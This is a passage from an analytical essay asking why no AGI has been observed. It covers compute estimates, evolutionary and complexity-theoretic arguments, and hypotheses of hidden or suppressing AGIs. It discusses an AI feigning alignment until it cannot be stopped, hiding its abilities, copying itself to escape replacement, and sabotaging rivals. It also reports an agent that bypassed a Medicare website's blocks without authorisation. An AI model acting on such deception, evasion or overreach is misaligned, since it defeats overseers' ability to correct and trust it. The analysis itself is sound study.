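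Anyone who distrusts shortcuts can ask what it would cost to simulate the neurons themselves. Shulman and Bostrom give the cost per neuron at several levels of detail, from a 2008 report on brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. Multiplying by 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, slightly more than a person has, gives these figures for a whole brain:

| Level of detail | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s per brain | Speed on Frontier |
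|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1–10 | 10<sup>11</sup>–10<sup>12</sup> | Over a million times faster than life |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10<sup>14</sup> | 12,000 times faster |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 10 times faster |
| Each neuron in many compartments | 10<sup>9</sup>–10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup>–10<sup>21</sup> | 100 to 1,000 times slower |

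Whether Frontier could emulate a brain, as Cogliati claims, depends on how much detail the emulation needs. If the parts of each neuron must be simulated separately, Frontier could take almost three years to simulate one day of thought. An emulation also needs a complete map of a person's brain, which computing power can't provide.

Even most of the less optimistic estimates are within Frontier's capacity. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people gave a median of 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for running an AGI five years after its first demonstration, a quarter of Frontier's speed. Byrnes thinks this is at least 3,000 times too high. If no existing computer could run an AGI, intelligence would have to depend on fine detail inside neurons, or on something else these estimates leave out. Either is possible, but language models already do a great deal of intellectual work without imitating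 neurons in any detail. Byrnes worries most that researchers might miss some principle that makes brains efficient and compensate with brute force, in which case the first AGIs would need far more computation than a brain does.

### The cost of training one

Training an AGI could take far more computation than running one, but nobody knows how much more. Byrnes compares two estimates. Raising a child to be a competent engineer at age 20 takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. But Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolating from language models, suggested that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much computation as running it for a year.

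Byrnes's 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s adds up to about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for a year of work. Taking 300 million for Karnofsky's ratio, the two estimates give very different bills:

| Training compared with a year of work | Training FLOP | Time on Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times, as for a person | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 15 hours |
| 300 million times | 9 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 25,000 years |

Both rows are about the same AGI, which would run on a gaming PC once it existed. Whether existing computers are powerful enough to create it depends almost entirely on how efficiently it learns.

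On Byrnes's figures, training LaMDA took more than five times as much computation as a human upbringing, but the model had nothing like an engineer's abilities. PaLM, a larger Google model from 2022, took 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 40 times as much as an upbringing. So if Byrnes is right about the brain, laboratories have had enough computing power for years but lack a method that learns as efficiently as a child does. If no such method exists for computers, or nobody finds one, laboratories may need the 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP or more that the pessimistic ratio implies.

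One explanation for the gap is that the brain is very large relative to the amount of experience it learns from. On this view, a network of that size would ideally learn from millions of years of experience, but our ancestors died long before they could get that much. A computer can be given all that experience, so training it takes more computation. Byrnes accepts part of this explanation but doubts that it accounts for most of the gap, partly because he thinks the brain stores far less than its number of synapses suggests.

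Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used comparisons like these to forecast AI. Her lowest starting point was the computation that one brain does by adulthood, about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Her highest was the computation that all nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Frontier at full speed does about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a year, which is dozens of times the lowest figure, but it would need about 10<sup>15</sup> years to reach the highest.

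The claim that computers are too slow to train an AGI is therefore plausible, but it is hard to separate from the claim that nobody has programmed one, because a better algorithm reduces the computation needed. If computation is the obstacle, the first AGI should appear in one of the largest data centres, soon after somebody builds one that is big enough, whereas if the obstacle is a missing idea, it could appear almost anywhere. Byrnes points out that people do far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or university group might find a much more efficient method.

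### What evolution shows about the search

Before anyone can train an AGI, they need a suitable design. Evolution produced one without any understanding, and several philosophers and engineers have taken this as a sign that people will manage it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared it with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people built aeroplanes. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do it, people probably can too, before long.

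Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. The modest version is only that creating intelligence can't be extremely hard if a blind process did it. The more ambitious version is a proposal to repeat the process by having programs mutate and compete inside a computer until something intelligent emerges.

They estimate what a full repeat would cost. The world has about 10<sup>19</sup> insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, that would make 10<sup>24</sup> neurons. They add a factor of ten for all other animals. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so to repeat their history in one year, a computer would have to simulate 10<sup>25</sup> neurons at a billion times the speed of life. With very simple neurons at 1,000 FLOP/s each, this comes to

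$$10^{25}\times10^{9}\times10^{3}=10^{37}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

Across all levels of detail, Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>. The least demanding neuron model they mention would give 10<sup>34</sup> by this calculation, so the low end looks optimistic. Even 10<sup>31</sup> is almost 10 trillion times Frontier's speed. At the ordinary rate of progress, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, computers would take nearly 90 years to reach 10<sup>31</sup> and over 170 to reach 10<sup>44</sup>.

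Engineers wouldn't have to repeat all of evolution. Much of natural selection acted on things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. Engineers could also grade programs on gradually harder tests, without waiting for whole lifetimes to pass. Shulman and Bostrom say that such shortcuts could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would bring most of the range within Frontier's reach, while five would make almost no practical difference.

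The modest version avoids these calculations, but it assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had produced them, just as we do. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. Observers like us can only live where evolution succeeded, so we may learn nothing from its success here about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

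How damaging this is depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should favor hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so the assumption favors that view by a factor of up to 10<sup>1000</sup>. No amount of biological evidence could realistically outweigh that, which many people would count against the assumption. Under the rival Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason only as if you were a random pick from some class of observers. If the class is all intelligent beings who evolved, every member sees that evolution succeeded, whether that was easy or hard, so our existence alone favors neither possibility.

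On the Self-Sampling Assumption, we need evidence that would have been different if intelligence were hard to evolve, and animals that aren't our ancestors provide some. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. Our existence required intelligence to evolve only along our own line, so these cases suggest that a clever animal can evolve from one with a simple nervous system without incredible luck.

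The evidence from these animals has two gaps. They all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons evolved only once, so the lucky step might have been the evolution of neurons. Also, none of them reached human-level intelligence. The kind of intelligence octopuses have might not scale up, just as a chess program can beat every human and still be useless for anything else.

Timing gives another kind of evidence. Suppose that intelligence required n "hard steps" in order, each so improbable that it would typically take longer than the whole time Earth can support life. The chance of completing all n within a time t is then roughly proportional to t<sup>n</sup>. Say that Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and that we appeared with 1.1 billion left. Among planets where intelligence evolves in time, the share where it does so at least this early is

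$$\left(\frac{4.4}{5.5}\right)^n=0.8^n$$

With seven hard steps this is 21%, which agrees with the economist Robin Hanson's calculation. With a hundred steps it would be about one in five billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

This limits how many hard steps there were but not how hard they were. Hanson compares them to locks that a burglar has to pick by trial and error within an hour. If we hear only about burglars who succeeded, the time they spent on a lock looks much the same whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years. A single step with odds of one in 10<sup>1000</sup> would therefore fit the dates. If that step came before the first neurons, it might not matter to engineers, because they don't have to recreate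 the cell.

The selection effect also doesn't change the estimates of the computing power needed to run a mind, because a brain does what it does with the neurons it has, however lucky evolution was. It affects only the inference that a search for intelligence is likely to succeed. We now have better evidence about that search than Shulman and Bostrom had in 2012. People have since found methods that produce fluent language and mathematical proofs, and the selection effect doesn't bias this evidence, because we would have been here to notice if they had failed. Their success makes it hard to believe that useful algorithms for intelligence are as rare as one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, although it doesn't show that the remaining ones are close to being found.

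### Could it be impossible?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that no computer, however fast, will achieve human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data, because the problem is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an intractable problem, the number of steps grows so fast that larger cases soon become impossible to solve in practice.

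They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, free of errors, each pairing a situation s with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. And her program A only has to do slightly better than chance, with a reasonable probability:

$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

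Here 𝒟<sub>n</sub> is the probability distribution that the situations come from, and n is the length of their descriptions. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, so the fraction is the chance that a random behaviour would pass as human. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1 over some power of n.

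The proof works by contradiction. It uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which you get examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit. Either a short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly from the string, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to say which. An earlier theorem shows that this puzzle is intractable.

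If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, you could give it the examples from the puzzle, let it produce a program, and test that program on new examples. If the program beat a coin toss, you would conclude that a perfect program exists, and if it didn't, that none does. Repeating this procedure enough times would make the answer reliable. You would then have solved an intractable puzzle efficiently, so Dr Ingenia's method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only until somebody tests it rigorously.

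Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in this reasoning. Dr Ingenia's method only needs to work on human behaviour, but the proof assumes that it will also work on examples from the puzzle, which can follow almost any pattern. The proof therefore rules out only a method that can learn every pattern, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some patterns can't be learned efficiently.

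Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that computers can't learn to classify those photographs, though they have done so since 2012. It would even show that they can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle unsolvable because puzzles of its general type are hard, even though some of them have a structure that makes them easy. Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure. For instance, chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely produce strings of random letters. A learning method can exploit such regularities if its design suits them, just as the design of the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet suited images.

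One idea for repairing the proof is that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones whose results nobody can predict from examples, such as the scrambling functions of cryptography. Guerzhoy replies that the written steps would then be part of the behaviour, and seeing them would make the learner's task easier. If the steps are hidden, the task becomes impossible but also uninteresting, because nobody can predict messages in a code whose secret key they have never seen, and we don't consider people unintelligent for failing at it. He claims only that it is still an open question whether AGI is possible.

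This seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Experience also counts against the wider conclusion. Writing is human behaviour, and language models predict the next word of a text far better than random guessing among thousands of possible words. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem concerns increasingly long and complex situations, and that good results on a limited range of them prove little. But then the theorem doesn't establish where the difficulty begins, and a system might become an AGI before reaching that point.

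Even a correct version of the proof wouldn't show that no computer could run an AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thought is a form of computation and that a suitable program therefore exists. They allow that this program might run efficiently, and claim only that nobody could find it in a reasonable time by learning from examples.

Their argument relies on Perfect-vs-Chance being NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a large class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution, but nobody has proved this, and the question is known as P versus NP. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, needs exponential time. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days,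 as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

The refutation leaves the theorem intact, because a method can take less than exponential time and still not run in polynomial time. For example, a method might need 2<sup>√n</sup> steps for a problem of size n. When n is 400, it needs about a million steps, while a method that needs 2<sup>n</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>120</sup>. When n is 10,000, it needs about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, which would take Frontier tens of thousands of years even at one step per FLOP. The refutation does weaken the claim that scaling up must take astronomical resources, since NP-hardness is no longer a good reason to expect exponential growth.

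A proof that P equals NP would completely undermine the theorem, while a proof that they differ would strengthen it. Even the latter wouldn't answer Guerzhoy's objection, because someone would still have to show that human behaviour is one of the patterns computers can't learn.

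## It exists but is hidden

If existing computers are good enough, somebody may already have built an AGI without the rest of us knowing. In Cogliati's version of this explanation, an AGI conceals itself, or people see what it does and take it for something else, such as a botnet. The reply to his post raised another possibility, that developers are keeping an AGI secret. These ideas rest on different assumptions and imply different traces:

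| | Developers keep it secret | It conceals itself | People mistake it for something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be true | Everybody who knows stays quiet | It can fool its developers from the start and has a reason to wait | It acts in the outside world and investigators misread the evidence |
| Chips | Large purchases, or a large share of a known company's chips | Only those of the model it appears to be, unless it copies itself | Other people's hijacked computers |
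| Electricity | Enough for a large site | Nothing unusual | Slightly higher bills for many owners |
| Staff | Perhaps hundreds who know | Nobody who knows, but many who test the model | Nobody who knows, but security researchers who study the code |
| Money | Probably billions of dollars | None, unless it earns or steals some | Theft, or payments for servers |
| Network traffic | Little | Large transfers if it copies itself elsewhere | A lot, which is how people usually notice botnets |

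A hidden AGI might also suppress its rivals, but that claim requires further assumptions. If people fail to recognise an AGI only because they disagree about definitions, it isn't hidden.

### What laboratories hold back

A company that built AGI would keep it secret at least briefly, because developers test a model before they announce it. Two cases from 2026 give an idea of how long the secrecy can last.

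Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. The system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety, came out six weeks later, on 7 April. Even then, only a few partners could use the model, and only for cyber defence, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the public release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June. That was 15 weeks after staff had started using Mythos Preview, but anyone could read about its abilities for the last nine of those weeks.

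Anthropic now restricts what customers may do with its models more than it restricts how intelligent a model they get. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two sets of safeguards, so vetted customers get fewer refusals from an equally intelligent system.

OpenAI's gap was shorter but more striking. Its 3 September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the new model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but the company had been training a better one since 28 August. On 1 September, it put that better model to work on the open Millennium Prize problems, mathematical questions with a $1 million prize each. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running on the internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September, after about 88 hours.

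OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September, 11 days after it began training the model, which it described as "significantly more capable" than Astra. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* noted that the public couldn't use the model. Outsiders knew about it because OpenAI had a proof to publish and chose to say where the proof came from. Satellite photographs of every OpenAI data centre would probably not have revealed that the model existed.

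Rumours are harder to control. OpenAI started working on the Millennium problems because it had heard that somebody else had solved two of them. It later traced the rumour to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had actually solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. News of their unpublished work had reached a competitor in an exaggerated form.

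A company that keeps its model secret also can't stop others from catching up. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is between released models. If the 15 weeks for Mythos Preview are typical, a downloadable model of about the same ability appears seven or eight months after the best internal one. So a laboratory that secretly built an AGI five years ago would have needed an enormous lead for no one to have matched it publicly by now. OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have such a lead over each other, since they published proofs of the same 47-year-old conjecture on the same day in November.

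Staff are another limit. Suppose that n people know a secret and that each has a chance p of revealing it in any given month. The chance that it lasts t months is

$$P(\text{secret lasts } t \text{ months})=(1-p)^{nt}$$

If 200 people know a secret and we assume each independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in any month, it has an 82% chance of lasting one month, 45% for four months, 9% for a year and about 1 in 160,000 for five years. These results depend heavily on the assumed 0.1%. If each person were a hundred times less likely to reveal the secret, it would have an 89% chance of lasting five years. Governments can sometimes achieve this level of secrecy. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed out of the newspapers until Hiroshima, although Soviet spies had found out about it.

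### Can a large project stay out of sight?

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that the Manhattan Project is a poor comparison because AI projects on that scale are much harder to hide. For example, Epoch AI expects the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, to need as much electricity as Seattle, about $32 billion in construction and equipment, and a few thousand builders from several organisations. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP, which Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* converts to about $122 billion today, enough for three or four sites like Abilene.

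The AI chips at these sites sit so close together that the equipment to cool them has to go outside, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: rows of cooling units with fans, backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Local permits often reveal more, because diesel generators pollute the air and their owners have to apply for permission to run them.

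From the cooling equipment, Epoch AI can estimate how much computing goes on inside:

$$\text{power of the computers}=\frac{\text{cooling per unit}\times\text{number of units}}{\text{allowance for other heat}}$$

Analysts can estimate the number of chips by dividing the total power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the supporting equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched the capacity stated in a permit. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of computing power consumption are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

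As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The rest isn't necessarily secret, because the database concentrates on large, recent sites, most of them in the United States, and nobody has catalogued all the others. But with about half of the capacity missing, the database can't rule out another large project.

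Smaller sites are the most obvious place to hide one. Epoch AI says that it is more likely to miss data centres below 100 megawatts, and that standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. The Abilene site should manage about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s on roughly a gigawatt, so a 100-megawatt site with similar chips could do about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Grok 4, a leading model of 2025 from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. The smaller site could do that in

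$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{2\times10^{20}}=2.5\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx 29\ \text{days}$$

at full speed. The computation that goes into leading models grows about fivefold each year, so a model one year newer would take almost five months. At Epoch AI's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost about $4 billion, which is within reach of many governments and a fair number of companies.

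So it seems possible to hide enough hardware to repeat what the public laboratories were doing a year or so ago. To build an AGI with it, though, the secret project would need a much better method than theirs. If Byrnes is right that an AGI could run on a gaming PC, satellites would not help find the project, but it would still need that better method.

It is hard to believe that somebody developed AGI long ago and told nobody. A commenter on *AGI Fermi Paradox* pointed out that the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published it openly. The commenter also expected secret projects to become more feasible. That was a good prediction, since AI companies now publish much less about how their best models work.

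An easier way to hide an AGI is to run it in a publicly known data centre. Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a site, or how much of it, because the contracts are secret. Analysts can use photographs of cooling units to estimate the most computation a company could be doing, but not to tell whether it is training an AGI, running a chatbot or solving the Navier–Stokes problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends satellite images as one tool among several for checking compliance with future agreements on AI.

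### An AGI that hides itself

Cogliati suggested that an AGI might wait until it was powerful enough to reveal itself safely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such an AI stops pretending.

Suppose an AI has goals its developers wouldn't approve of. While it is weak, they can retrain it or switch it off, and either would prevent it from achieving those goals. If it understands this, its best plan is to behave well, so that they trust it and give it more freedom and resources. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it has no reason to keep pretending. A friendly AI would also behave well while it was weak, so developers can't tell the two apart by their good behaviour at that stage.

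Good behaviour is almost certain whether an AI is safe or only pretending to be, so by Bayes's rule, observing it barely changes the odds between the two. Bostrom concludes only that good behaviour shouldn't reassure us much, whereas Earl Warren treated the absence of sabotage as a reason for more alarm.

thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, applies the argument to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic called its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one whose behaviour best fits what its developers intend. thezvi replies that a model this capable would look well-behaved whether or not it was. He quotes a comparison by Eliezer Yudkowsky with the civil service exams of imperial China: the cleverest candidate will write the best essays on Confucian ethics, because predicting what the examiner wants is a matter of ability.

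Bostrom's argument is mainly about hidden motives, whereas Cogliati's explanation needs hidden abilities. Mythos is widely known to exist and to be very capable, even if its motives are uncertain. For AGI to go unnoticed, a system would also have to seem less capable than it is. Tests can understate a model's abilities, and Anthropic admitted that oversights in its testing of Mythos Preview had created this risk. But underestimating a few skills is very different from missing a general intelligence entirely.

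The AI would also have to hide from the beginning. Abilities usually improve during training, so a system should go through a stage when it is clever enough to want to deceive people but not clever enough to get away with it. Developers should catch some clumsy attempts before a perfect one succeeds. thezvi thinks a model would have to be "quite a lot smarter" than Mythos to disguise a severe problem across so many tests, though he also thinks fairly simple strategies would work if a model settled on them unnoticed during training.

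Catching the clumsy attempts may not help much if developers respond badly. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, complains in the same post that companies retrain a model until the warning sign disappears and then call the result aligned. If he is right, the next model might have the same problem with fewer warning signs. This is a good reason to worry about future systems, but it gives little reason to think that an AGI is already hiding. We would still expect to have seen the earlier failures, and nobody has shown that the models behind the recorded failures are more general than they appear.

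Waiting is also risky for the AI because a newer model may replace it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, released Fable 5 in June and had version 5.1 ready by September. A model that plans to wait a few years may not be running by then, and its successor may have other goals. It could try to copy itself to computers elsewhere, but it would leave traces in network traffic and need hardware that can run it.

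Cogliati also suggests that an AGI might keep quiet for a kinder reason, to avoid causing a panic. It would still need to be able to fool everyone who works with it.

### How quickly people notice

Several AI agents acted on real outside systems without permission in 2026. A case in Australia suggests how long such behaviour can go unnoticed.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then got around the Medicare site's blocks and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

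Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the rest from documents released in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

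Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the incident. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency after agent* counts the time from the breach to the email. OpenAI took up to eight weeks of that time to detect the incident and another four to report it. The company said it had spent those four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*.

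Those eight weeks might have been longer without a bigger incident. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI began its review after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Services Australia appears to have learned of the breach only from the email.

The breach makes it easier to believe that an AI could do something significant outside its laboratory and go unnoticed for weeks, even though its developers had the records. The problem may be worse than this case suggests, because OpenAI eventually found this incident, and nobody knows how many others remain undiscovered.

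The Medicare agent's breach is poor evidence for a hidden AGI, however. The agent was looking for statistics, and nothing in the published account suggests that it tried to conceal its actions, which OpenAI could find by searching old records. The breach also did little damage, and a more harmful one would probably have been discovered sooner.

A hidden AGI would have to avoid discovery repeatedly. Suppose each unauthorised action independently has an even chance of being discovered within two months. An AI that took 12 such actions would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of keeping all of them hidden for two months each. A careful AGI could have much better odds, particularly if it did almost nothing, but it would then gain little power from hiding.

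On many estimates, a botnet would have enough raw computing speed to run an AGI. The median forecast on Metaculus was that this would take 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, equivalent to about 4,000 of the gaming cards that Byrnes considered. Slow internet connections between the machines would be a serious handicap unless the AGI was small enough to fit on one gaming PC. Botnets are a strange place to hide, however, because security companies look for them, take their software apart and try to shut them down. Many gigabytes of neural network would stand out from the simple spam-sending program an investigator might expect.

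### Hidden or absent

We would see no sign of AGI whether it was perfectly hidden or didn't exist, so the choice between these explanations depends on how plausible each was beforehand. Nonexistence requires fewer assumptions. For a hidden AGI to exist, somebody must have succeeded in building it, it or its developers must have wanted to hide it, and nobody can have slipped up since. If, for illustration, these had probabilities of 10%, 50% and 20%, the chance that all three are true would be 1%.

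Visible progress in AI is stronger evidence against some versions of this explanation than others. A company that had owned an AGI for years should have pulled far ahead of its competitors, or at least stopped spending so much on methods that don't work. But the leading companies remain close together and are still fixing ordinary problems with training. An AGI that hides from everybody and changes nothing would fit this evidence as well as no AGI does, but only because it would have no effects anyone could check.

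Short-lived secrecy is a different matter. If a laboratory built an AGI next year, its staff would probably know for some weeks before the public did, as they did with Mythos Preview. Take a 50% chance of one before 2028, the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range for an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Spread it evenly over the roughly 14 months that their forecast covers, and assume that the developers keep the system secret for six weeks. On a typical day in that period, the chance that such a system exists in secret is about

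$$0.5\times\frac{42\ \text{days}}{417\ \text{days}}\approx5\%$$

With a gap of 15 weeks, the chance is about 13%. With Davidson's 1 in 370 chance per year and a six-week gap, it is about 0.03%. The probability is therefore small but worth taking seriously if AGI is close, and negligible otherwise. If progress is speeding up, the probability should also be lower than average early in the period.

Secrecy could explain why we haven't heard of an AGI built last month, but Cogliati was asking about more than a decade without any sign of one. Developers would have to keep the secret through staff departures, rival discoveries and many generations of hardware. No documented gap between an internal model and a public one has lasted nearly that long.

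## Something outside prevents it

A hidden AGI would not explain why none of the laboratories working in public has succeeded, unless it also stopped people from building a second one. *AGI Fermi Paradox* suggests that AGI could be prevented by an existing AGI of this kind, by wary extraterrestrials, or by the operators of a simulation trying to save resources.

### An AGI that tolerates no rival

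*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively control the main features of its territory. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine that nobody else can stop.

A machine like that would have an obvious motive for preventing AGI, because another AGI is one of the few things that could threaten it. It might also have the means. Bostrom argues that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to keep others from catching up. He adds that a superintelligent singleton could be "virtually undetectable" in daily life if it only enforced a few background conditions. He was describing a possible future, though, and didn't suggest that a singleton already exists.

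The machine might enforce a ban on AGI by corrupting training runs, slipping errors into chip designs, or tempting promising researchers into other fields. Engineers would then see good methods fail for reasons they couldn't find.

It is odd that a superintelligence that wants no rivals would let preventing them become so much harder. In 2011, it could have set the field back a long way by discouraging a few dozen people who worked on neural networks. Now it would have to watch an industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were operating at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million. A singleton that watched only those three companies would have missed three quarters of the world's AI computing.

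The jealous AGI, like a merely hidden one, must have been built and gone unnoticed. It must also want to stop its rivals and be able to stop them everywhere. With the last section's invented numbers, a hidden AGI had a 1% chance. If each of the two extra conditions has an even chance, that falls to 0.25%.

An AGI that stops others from being built also can't explain why there was no AGI before it. If it appeared in 2015, for example, something else must explain why nobody had built one by 2014. Presumably people didn't know how, and that may well explain why no AGI has been observed since 2015 too.

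### Aliens who guard the Earth

The astronomer John Ball proposed in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) that intelligent aliens may be almost everywhere but don't interact with us because they have set us aside in a kind of wilderness area or zoo. *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen, 2015) quotes Ball's prediction that we will never find them, because they don't want to be found and have the technology to ensure it.

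Ball's aliens leave us alone, so they wouldn't stop us from building an AGI. Aliens who did stop us would have to be more like park rangers, who leave the animals alone but put out a fire before it spreads beyond the park. They might see an AGI that could leave Earth as such a fire. The commenter who replied to Cogliati imagined something similar, an alien presence that hides from hostile AGIs and watches for civilisations that are about to create one.

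Aliens who reached Earth could probably stop us from building AGI. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, point out that people have had radio for only about a century, so any aliens we meet have probably had advanced technology for far longer and could easily destroy us. Switching off a few data centres would be much easier. But Baum and colleagues also suggest that hidden aliens may be waiting for us to reach some milestone, such as faster travel or international unity, before revealing themselves. If AGI is the milestone, they should want to see whether we reach it rather than prevent it.

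The guards would have to be here already, and neither they nor the news that prompted them to come could have travelled faster than light. If aliens learned of AI research from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, and whatever they sent in response has reached us by now, they live at most 35 light years away. If they reacted to Watson in 2011, the limit is about 7.5 light years, which includes only a handful of stars. Guards stationed in the solar system beforehand would avoid this limit, but they must have been hiding here since before there was any AI to prevent.

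Nobody has seen such aliens, just as nobody has seen the jealous AGI. Sandberg and colleagues' figures imply a chance of between 0.4% and 47% that the Galaxy contains any other civilisation. The chance that one has come here, hidden itself, and secretly forbidden AGI must be much lower. Hart's objection to wildlife preserves also applies, unless the first species to arrive is strong enough to enforce the ban on the others.

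### The simulation argument

The simulation hypothesis has an advantage over the other two, which is that there is a serious argument for it that has nothing to do with the absence of AGI. Bostrom published it in 2003 as *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* It concerns "posthuman" civilisations, which have developed far enough to run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors. As Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, restates it, at least one of three claims is true:

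1. Humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches a posthuman stage.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of its own evolutionary history.
3. We almost certainly live in a computer simulation.

The 2003 paper supports this by counting people. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

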